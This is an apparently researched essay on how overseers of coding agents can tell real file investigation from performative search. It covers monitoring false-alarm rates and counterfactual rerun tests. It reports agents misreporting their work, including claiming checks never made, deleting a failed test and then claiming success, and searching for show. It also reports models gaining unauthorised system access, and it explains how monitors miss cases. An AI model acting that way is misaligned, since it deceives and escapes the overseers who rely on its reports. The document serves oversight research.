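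Qin and Xie measured how often this happens in 287 of their cases, which covered three kinds of job:

- Given a description of a code change, find the related tests.
- Given a reviewer's comment on one file, find the other files needed to act on it.
- Given the output of a failing test, find the file that causes the failure.

GPT-5.4-mini touched none of the needed files in 35.2% of cases. Codex missed them all in 27.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. When the agents did reach a needed file, they typically did so by the second or third file they touched, so the misses don't look like searches that stopped just short of a needed file.

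These agents only had to choose files. An agent that also had to write and test a fix might have found the right file later, for example after a test failed. Qin and Xie took most of their labels from the files that the projects' developers changed, and an agent might have managed with a file they didn't label. So the figures don't show that 27% to 35% of fixes would fail, only that a missing file is common enough for an overseer to look for routinely and too common to treat as proof of a problem.

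### Listing the expected path

To notice a missing file, an overseer needs some idea of which files to expect. Foraging theory suggests a way to work this out from the cues that were available to the agent:

1. Before reading the trajectory, read the task and look through the project's folders. List the files a sensible searcher would want to see, and note the cue for each one.
2. While reading the trajectory, add files that became promising along the way, because every search result or error message supplies new cues.
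3. Mark the strong cues that the agent ignored and the weak cues that it pursued.
4. For each mark, write down an innocent explanation and a worrying one, then look for something that would tell them apart.

The overseer should write the first list before reading the agent's explanations, because almost any route looks natural once someone has given reasons for it. In Lawrance's study, the bug report predicted programmers' next moves better than their stated aims did. If agents resemble those programmers, the task is a better starting point than the agent's stated aims.

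*AgentLens* (2026) describes a related method that compares an agent's run with references built from several passing solutions and locates where the run diverges. With this method, an overseer doesn't have to guess what belongs on the list. But an overseer reviewing new work doesn't have several passing solutions.

For the Swiss invoices, the bug report suggests `billing/invoice_email.py` and `billing/currency.py`. An overseer who knows that CHF means Swiss francs would add `billing/chf_rules.py`. The program must also get the customer's country from somewhere, probably `core/customers.py`, and `tests/test_invoices.py` should show what a correct invoice looks like. Here is an invented run to compare with that list:

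| Step | What the agent did | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the `billing`, `core` and `tests` folders | Expected | – |
| 2 | Searched for "currency" and got matching lines from six files | Expected | – |
| 3 | Read `billing/currency.py`, which chooses a currency for each country | Expected | – |
| 4 | Read `billing/refunds.py` | Refunds may use the right currency and offer code to copy | It opened another file in the folder for no reason |
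| 5 | Read all 2,400 lines of `core/orders.py` | One large read takes fewer turns than several small ones | It didn't know what it was looking for |
| 6 | Read `core/customers.py` | Expected | – |
| 7 | Read `billing/currency.py` again, though nothing had changed | The harness had compacted the context | It had lost track of what it had read |
| 8 | Edited `billing/currency.py` without opening `invoice_email.py` or `chf_rules.py` | The search in step 2 had printed the lines it needed | It guessed what those two files do |
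| 9 | Ran the currency tests, which passed, but not the invoice tests | It chose the tests closest to its edit | It avoided a test that might fail |
| 10 | Read `deploy/settings.py` | The file might set a default currency | It was reading without a question in mind |
| 11 | Ran the same currency tests again | It wanted to rule out a fluke | It was stuck in a routine |
| 12 | Reported that it had "checked the invoice emails and the Swiss rounding rules" | It meant the lines it saw in step 2 | It claimed checks that it never made |

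Steps 4, 5 and 10 follow weak cues, but competent programmers often look in files like these, so the overseer can probably ignore those steps. Steps 7 and 11 repeat earlier work. For step 7, the trajectory should show whether the harness compacted the context after step 3. Step 11 used very few resources, whatever the reason for it. The overseer can easily resolve step 9 by running the invoice tests.

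Steps 8 and 12 need more attention because they involve strong cues that the agent ignored. Suppose the overseer goes back to the output of step 2 and finds one line from `invoice_email.py`, `currency = order.currency`, and nothing from `chf_rules.py`. The emails take their currency from the order. The edit may work if an order gets its currency from the function the agent edited, but if the order stores its currency when the customer pays, invoices for existing orders will still be wrong. The agent read `core/orders.py` in step 5 and may have worked out which is the case, but the overseer can check the same file in a few minutes.

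The claim about the rounding rules has no such support. The shop's code is private, the agent never opened the file, and no search printed a line from it. The statement is false whether the agent meant to mislead or just wrote the kind of summary that usually follows a fix. From the comparison, the overseer has found a place in the code to check and a false statement in the report. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra reading influenced the fix. That would take a different test, such as rerunning the agent without that reading.

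### How good is the list?

The method depends on the overseer's list, and cues alone may not produce a good one. Qin and Xie also tested programs that rank a project's files by how well they match the task. On the same 287 cases, the best program's top five files included at least one needed file 41% of the time, and its top 20 did 79% of the time. A person who understands the project should do better, but a short list based on names and matching words will often contain none of the needed files.

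Needed files were particularly hard to find from failing tests, because the output usually lists the test and some nearby code, while the fault may be in a file that isn't listed. In these cases, one program that matched text by meaning found a needed file in its top 20 only 53% of the time, compared with 90% for a program that used the links between files. An overseer drawing up the list should therefore follow those links, as PFIS does, as well as matching words.

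A list of 20 files can still help an overseer find needed files that the agent missed. Codex with GPT-5.4 touched no needed file in 27.2% of cases, and in about three-fifths of those the best program had a needed file in its top 20. But most of the 20 files would be irrelevant, so the overseer would have to search through them for any that were needed.

Sometimes no file in the project needs changing. Qin and Xie included 50 issues that the projects' maintainers attributed to an outside service, another project or a mistake by the user. An agent that searched widely on one of these, changed nothing and said so would have done the job properly, even though its trajectory would look like a failure.

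### False alarms

An organisation that runs thousands of agents can't compare every trajectory with a list by hand. It needs an automatic check that flags suspicious runs for a person to review. If the problem is rare, most of those flags will be wrong even when the check is good:

share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one run in 1,000 has a real problem, and a check of the files the agent read catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of sound runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 have a problem, and the check catches 90 of them and misses ten. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound runs, so only 90 of the 5,085 flags are right, or about one in 56. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag, finding those 90 problems takes nearly 1,700 hours.

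One in 1,000 is a realistic rate for serious misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Among other things, the model looked for "overselling", where an agent gives a misleadingly good account of its work. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted. The model found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. At those rates, one in four of the flags raised by the imaginary check above would be correct in the public collection, and one in 56 in Transluce's.

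For half of its flags to be right when only one run in 1,000 has a problem, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one sound run in 1,100. Zhang's judge may have come close to that rate. It flagged 0.1% of Transluce's sessions for severe overselling, so its wrong flags can't have exceeded that share. To avoid wrong flags, Zhang had designed the judge to count a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences. The 0.1% rate doesn't show how many severe cases the judge missed.

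A check based on unusual file reads is very unlikely to be that precise, because ordinary runs contain many of them. Suppose each step of a sound run has a 3% chance of looking odd. If the steps are independent, 78% of 50-step runs will contain at least one odd step. Agents also skip needed files too often for skipped files to work as an alarm for rare misconduct. If an agent skips every needed file in 27% of its runs, as Codex did, and one run in 1,000 has a serious problem, at most about one in 270 flags would be correct, even if the alarm caught every problem.

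A second check helps only if it errs on different runs from the first. Two independent checks with the same error rates would both flag 81 of the 100 problems and about 250 sound runs, so roughly one shared flag in four would point to a real problem. But if one check looks for long searches and the other for repeated reads, a difficult issue is likely to set off both, even when the run is sound.

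The same hypothetical check would be right much more often when flagging ordinary mistakes. If one run in ten rested on a bad diagnosis, two-thirds of the check's flags would be correct. Search records are therefore more useful for deciding which code changes to review carefully than for detecting rare misconduct.

### Monitoring in practice

No study seems to have measured how accurately people or models can tell a sound coding search from an unsound one by reading the trajectory. The closest evidence comes from companies and institutes that monitor agents for more serious problems.

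Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth case, which Anthropic discovered the following month while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The overseer's search failed in the same way as a coding agent's search does when the agent never opens the right file.

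Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as severe. Such a broad first check was practical because a model rather than a person reviewed the flagged transcripts. Finding all four known cases is only limited evidence that the scan catches most such cases, since a scan that catches half of them would still find all four one time in 16.

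The records may also be getting harder to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's tests, which indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically review both an agent's actions and its written reasoning, so if the reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on actions such as searches and file reads.

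In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The company's safeguards include automated monitoring after the fact and reviews of proposed code changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

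Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the monitoring from a description of it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The monitors they had doubts about have much more information than a list of opened files, so such a list alone can hardly justify greater confidence.

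## How can real investigation be told from performative search?

A search is real to the extent that different findings would have changed what the agent did next. If no finding could have done so, the search is performative, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. To find out whether reading `core/orders.py` affected an agent's edit to the Swiss invoices, an overseer needs to know what the agent would have done if the file had said something else.

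For one action and one alternative finding, this gives a number between 0 and 1:

influence = |P(action | actual finding) − P(action | alternative finding)|

P is the probability that the agent takes the action after seeing that finding. An influence of 0 means the agent is equally likely to take the action in both cases, and 1 means the finding fully determines whether the agent takes it.

By this definition, a search that finds nothing can still be real. Before changing a function, an agent might search for other code that uses it and find none. It would have made the same edit without searching, but if it had found three uses, it would have edited those places too. So skipping a search and changing its result are different experiments. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) replay runs with a different action at one step. They never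 invent a tool's output, because that would measure something else, but a test for performative search has to invent it.

A single alternative finding that changes the agent's action is enough to show that its search was real. If an overseer tries five alternatives and the action stays the same, the search may still have been real, because some other finding might have changed the action.

### Four reasons for the same search

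Suppose the agent had already decided on its edit when it opened `core/orders.py`, and then made the edit as planned. The trajectory could look the same whichever of these reasons it had:

| Why the agent read the file | Would a contrary finding change the edit? | What else could identify the reason |
|---|---|---|
| To check a settled view | Yes | The agent gives the same answer before and after reading |
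| Out of habit copied from training | No | It reads just as much where reading can't help |
| To make the work look thorough | No | It reads less when it expects no reviewer |
| To mislead the overseer | Usually no | Its written reasoning or internal activations reveal the aim |

Rerunning the agent with an altered file can separate a genuine check from the other three. Habit and display are harder to tell apart, because a reward for visible effort works by creating a habit. A model trained with such a reward may read extra files even when nobody is watching, without any reasoning about an audience. Researchers could tell some agents that a reviewer will see their searches and tell others that nobody will, but this would reveal only display that depends on an audience. They would have to compare models trained with different rewards to learn where a fixed habit came from.

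Showing that an agent intended to mislead requires evidence that it expected the reading to be useless and wanted the overseer to believe it was useful. A list of searches can't provide that evidence. A real search doesn't prove honesty either, since an agent can investigate carefully and then misreport what it found.

### Information as a sign of competence

People also gather information they don't use. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, argued that organisations do this partly because gathering information signals competence. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a summary of the paper on the management blog Eight to Late, lists symptoms such as managers looking for supporting information after they have decided, or asking for more before using what they have. It quotes Feldman and March as writing that people "ask for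 reports and do not read them".

Some of their explanations have nothing to do with appearances. People can process only a limited amount of information, and those who collect it often aren't the ones who use it. Managers also know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they try to anticipate more outcomes than they can consider. But decisions can also be rituals, in which a large volume of information reassures everyone that the decision was rational. *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie* (Abrahamson and Beaumard, 2008) describes organisations as displaying a symbolic front to reassure the people they depend on for resources. Such a front can reassure people without containing false statements, so the table needs separate rows for display and deception.

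The ordinary explanations have close counterparts in agents, which can have crowded contexts or search on behalf of another agent. The symbolic explanation applies only if there is someone whose approval matters. For a model, that would be the people or other models that graded its work in training.

There is some evidence that people reward signs of effort. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users comparing answers from models that search the web tended to prefer those with more citations. Irrelevant citations counted almost as much as those that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). For questions about research, however, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, though they did favour longer answers. Both results concern the answers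 users see rather than the searches in a log, which most users never read. Model judges do read logs, and *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a test for whether they prefer longer trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewarding activity produces activity. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for any tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a milder version, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-cropping tool. The bonus increased both the calls that corrected mistakes and the calls that spoiled answers the model would have got right without the tool.

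But models also search too much when they aren't rewarded for searching. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls during training that rewarded only correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says models trained without efficiency rewards search repeatedly with no gain in accuracy, which "looks like diligence". *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) also points to rewards that don't penalize effort as the cause.

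Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always have this effect. In the visual reasoning experiment, a model trained that way almost never used its tools. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that search agents trained on outcomes alone sometimes repeated the same query or failed to search when they needed to.

Graders could well put the same pressure on models that Feldman and March saw in organisations, but nobody seems to have shown that this pressure is why coding agents read code they don't use. Habit explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, and an overseer who sees a lot of fruitless searching has little reason to suspect that the agent is searching only to look diligent.

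### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The easiest test would be to ask the agent which files it used, or to have another model read the trajectory and judge. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, checked both methods on a related problem. They gave twelve models written procedures ("skills") for solving logic problems. Each model solved 300 problems with the skill and again without it. After answering, it said whether it had used the skill. If removing the skill changed the answer, they counted the answer as dependent on the skill.

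They distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In "performative use", the agent claims to have used the skill although removing it makes no difference. In "silent uptake", the skill changes the answer but the agent doesn't credit it.

| Sign that the agent used the skill | Share of runs with the sign | Share of those where removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent said it had used the skill | 95% | 32% |
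| The agent mentioned the skill in its reasoning | 7% | 37% |
| The reasoning resembled the skill | 49% | 31% |
| Another model judged that it had used the skill | 76% | 31% |

Removing the skill changed the answer in about 34% of all runs. None of the four signs did much better than picking runs at random. Teams of agents that had received no skills still named some in at least 97% of logic problems. However, the form they filled in was designed to record a skill, which may have encouraged them to name one.

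These results don't transfer directly to files. A model may already know how to chain logical rules, so removing the instructions often doesn't hurt its performance, but it can't already know what is in a private company's `core/orders.py`. An unchanged answer may also still depend on the skill in the sense used here, because a different skill might have changed it. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat an agent's claim that a file informed its edit as evidence that the file did.

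Seeing the whole trajectory can also skew a judge's verdict. He et al. varied how much of a run a model judge could see when it decided which step was to blame for the outcome, and the judge shifted blame towards later steps when it could see them. An overseer asking whether a search was sensible should therefore first judge it using only the trajectory up to that search.

### Changing what the file says

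A more reliable test is to rerun the agent with different content in the file:

1. Choose one read and one decision that it should affect. Write down a finding that would justify a different decision.
2. Restore the project and the agent's context to their state just before the read.
3. Continue the run several times with the original file, to see how often the agent makes the same decision anyway.
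4. Continue it the same number of times with the altered file. Make the same change wherever else the fact appears, such as in tests or comments.
5. Compare how often the agent makes the original decision in each set.

For the Swiss invoices, suppose `core/orders.py` shows that the shop looks up an order's currency in `billing/currency.py` each time it sends an invoice. Editing that one file then fixes every invoice. In the altered version, the order stores its currency when the customer pays, so the same edit is no longer enough. Here are invented results for two agents:

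| | Same edit, original file | Same edit, altered file | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 of 20 reruns | 19 of 20 reruns | 0 |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 reruns | 6 of 20 reruns | 0.65 |

Agent B's reading was real investigation. If the file made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. In the original run, Agent B may have made exactly the edit it had planned before opening the file, but reading the file was still a check that could have failed.

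Reading the file had no detectable influence on Agent A's edit. The agent may have read the file out of habit or missed the relevant line. Twenty reruns also can't rule out a small influence. If the altered file lowered the chance of the same edit from 95% to 85%, the agent would still have about an 18% chance of making that edit in at least 19 of 20 reruns.

The reruns with the original file are essential because agents don't always repeat themselves. Suppose an agent departs from its usual edit 5% of the time at random. If an overseer tests each of 30 reads with a single altered rerun, one or two reads will appear to matter by chance. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document at a time from a list of ten search results, replays the run from that point, and attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. This is valid only if the agent would have repeated its original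 actions exactly had the document stayed in the list.

Some researchers withhold the content instead of altering it. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that trace faults in data systems to their causes. When a tool call first reveals a key piece of evidence, the researchers replace it with a notice that access is restricted, then let the agent continue. The diagnosis changed in only a modest share of cases. *DataTrace* cautions that the agent may have found the same evidence elsewhere, and that the experiment didn't repeat the unmasked runs to measure chance variation. The notice also gives the agent new information, and the agent might respond by looking elsewhere or guessing. Altering the content is a better way to test whether the agent's decision follows from what is in the file.

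Redundant evidence can hide a real influence. If `core/orders.py` and `tests/test_invoices.py` both show how orders store their currency, altering only one may not change the agent's decision, so the overseer has to alter both together to see the effect. Testing every combination of ten files would take 1,024 versions of the project, or 20,480 runs at 20 reruns each, so in practice the overseer has to guess which files contain the same evidence.

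An experiment by He and colleagues shows how long it can take to measure the effects of individual steps. They used 499 tasks in which an agent had to find the files relevant to an issue. For 38 of the tasks, they resumed runs from 190 intermediate points, and the 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours. Even so, the effects of individual steps on the final result were too weak to estimate reliably. An overseer will probably learn more by testing whether one suspicious read affected one important decision than by trying to score every step.

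He and his colleagues could at least restore each agent's context exactly, because no harness had compacted it. After a compaction, researchers can't do this unless the trajectory includes the summary. Training on a measure of influence is also risky, because the measure may become meaningless once a model learns to score well on it.

### Answering before the search

An easier test doesn't require altering any files. The overseer pauses a copy of the run just before the agent reads a file, asks what edit it would make, and asks again just after the read. In *JET*, Choi and colleagues similarly force an answer after every step of a search. If the answer changes, and repeated answers at the same point don't vary much, the file probably influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have been confirming its view or only appearing to investigate, and telling these apart requires showing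 it content that contradicts that view.

The order of events in the trajectory gives a rougher version of the same information. A search made before the agent settled on an answer had more chance to affect it than one made afterward. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes an agent that had already correctly identified Sergio Costa as the answer to a question, then kept issuing the same query to verify a detail. The repeats retrieved no new documents, so they had very little chance of changing anything.

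But searching after a decision can be worthwhile. In *Done, But Still Working*, agents sometimes revised a code change that had already passed a test. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that had unreliable tools with agents that received no evidence. When agents queried the tool again to verify a result, they often just returned to the answer they would have given without evidence, so returning to the original answer after an extra search isn't proof of good checking.

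Someone who settles on a wrong answer may also keep searching for information about it. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) counts a web search as biased in this way if most of its queries concern a single wrong candidate. Applying this test requires knowing the correct answer, so an overseer reviewing new work can't use it.

### Performative reasoning

Researchers have studied a similar problem in models' written reasoning, where they can measure more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires multi-step graduate-level reasoning.

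They then tried to predict the model's final answer from each part of its reasoning, using three methods:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.
- A forced answer, for which they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, another model that read the reasoning so far and said which answer it had reached, if any.

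On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers could often predict the final choice from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the probe and the monitor improved. A difference near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did.

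| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 runs on easier questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. For instance, when asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence never changed. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on the easier questions by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance.

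Some of the apparent hesitation was real. The model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation more than twice as often per step in the less confident runs. In one of these, about a line of Python code, the probe had become 90% confident in an answer that suited an older version of the language. The model then noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

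The Python case shows that even a view that is 90% settled can change. Predicting an answer early therefore doesn't prove that the remaining work couldn't have changed it. This is especially true of search, because a file can contain information that the model couldn't have produced by reasoning over what it already has.

Forced answers probably work on coding agents as well as on multiple-choice questions, and they need no access to a model's internals. The effect of difficulty probably carries over too, so agents should do more performative search on bugs they recognise at once than on harder ones. Nobody seems to have tested this.

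Probes are harder to transfer to coding agents because Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to choose among four options, and a code change has no fixed set of options. A probe for search might have to predict something simpler, such as which file the agent will edit. Outsiders also can't read the activations of most commercial models.

### Do agents act on what they find?

If search were mostly performative, agents would rarely respond to surprising results. In experiments, they respond strongly to some results and hardly at all to others.

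He et al. found that what an agent has just seen helps predict where it goes next. When an agent moved to a target it had not visited before, a simple predictor based on the latest tool output included that target in its top three predictions 33% of the time, compared with 6% for a predictor based on links between files. Earlier tool output had mentioned 69% of the new targets. The agent could have planned to open some of those files anyway, so these figures don't prove that the output influenced its choices, but they are consistent with an agent that follows cues as it finds them.

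Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where they altered what tools returned. They asked 14 models 418 factual questions without tools, three times each, and counted a question as known if at least two answers were right. Then they let the agents search the web but replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. The agents gave the wrong answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had known. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after seeing the altered results.

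In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and two other leading models abandoned between 33% and 40% of their correct answers. These searches were real under the definition used here, because the results changed the agents' answers, but they made those answers worse. An overseer who rewards searches only for changing answers would therefore reward gullibility as well as investigation.

The agents used some judgement. When the false answer was obviously unrelated, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they adopted it only 12.6% of the time. But in some runs, the agent questioned the result in its reasoning, and even stated the correct value, then passed on the false one without a warning. An agent's written doubts about a result are therefore no better a sign of what determined its answer than a written claim to have used the result.

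Agents are more likely to respond to contrary evidence when it is explicit. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials and made some of their tools fail. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so explicit errors raised the rate by 64.5 points and plausible wrong values by only 32. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer problems than their simpler counterparts but changed their plans more often, and recovered about equally well. An overseer should therefore check both whether an agent mentions a contrary finding and what it does next.

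Agents can also find decisive information and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions in the agents' environments. For SWE-bench Verified, they added a file, `solution.sh`, to the agent's working folder. They recorded whether the agent saw the file, for example in a folder listing, and whether any later command referred to it.

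| Benchmark | Runs where the agent saw the solution | Runs where it used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code issues) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. In AppWorld, agents could read documentation stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task". This documentation appeared in 97.5% of runs by one model, gpt-oss-120b, but the model called the command in 0.5% of runs.

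This result is awkward for foraging theory, because it is hard to imagine a stronger cue that takes less effort to follow. The rates alone can't rule out that the agents recognised the file and avoided it because using it would be cheating, or because they suspected a trap. But gpt-oss-120b opened the solution more often when it could reason more, in 17% of SWE-bench runs at high reasoning effort against less than 1% at low effort. Agents also opened it less often when they had a dedicated editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suspect that such a tool leads agents to fall back on learned routines, which would mean they passed over the file out of habit.

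Giving an agent a result in a less convenient form can have a similar effect. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. Some received the simulator's report in their context, while others had to find what they needed in a saved file, using a table of contents. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents using the saved file were less likely to give it as their answer.

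These findings are compatible if agents readily accept an answer to a question they asked but often overlook things they weren't looking for. Engländer and colleagues similarly conclude that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect, and seldom to revise their strategy. An overseer testing a search should therefore try more than one alteration. For example, an agent that looks up a currency code in `chf_rules.py` may copy whatever code it finds there, but ignore a comment two lines above that the shop no longer uses the file.
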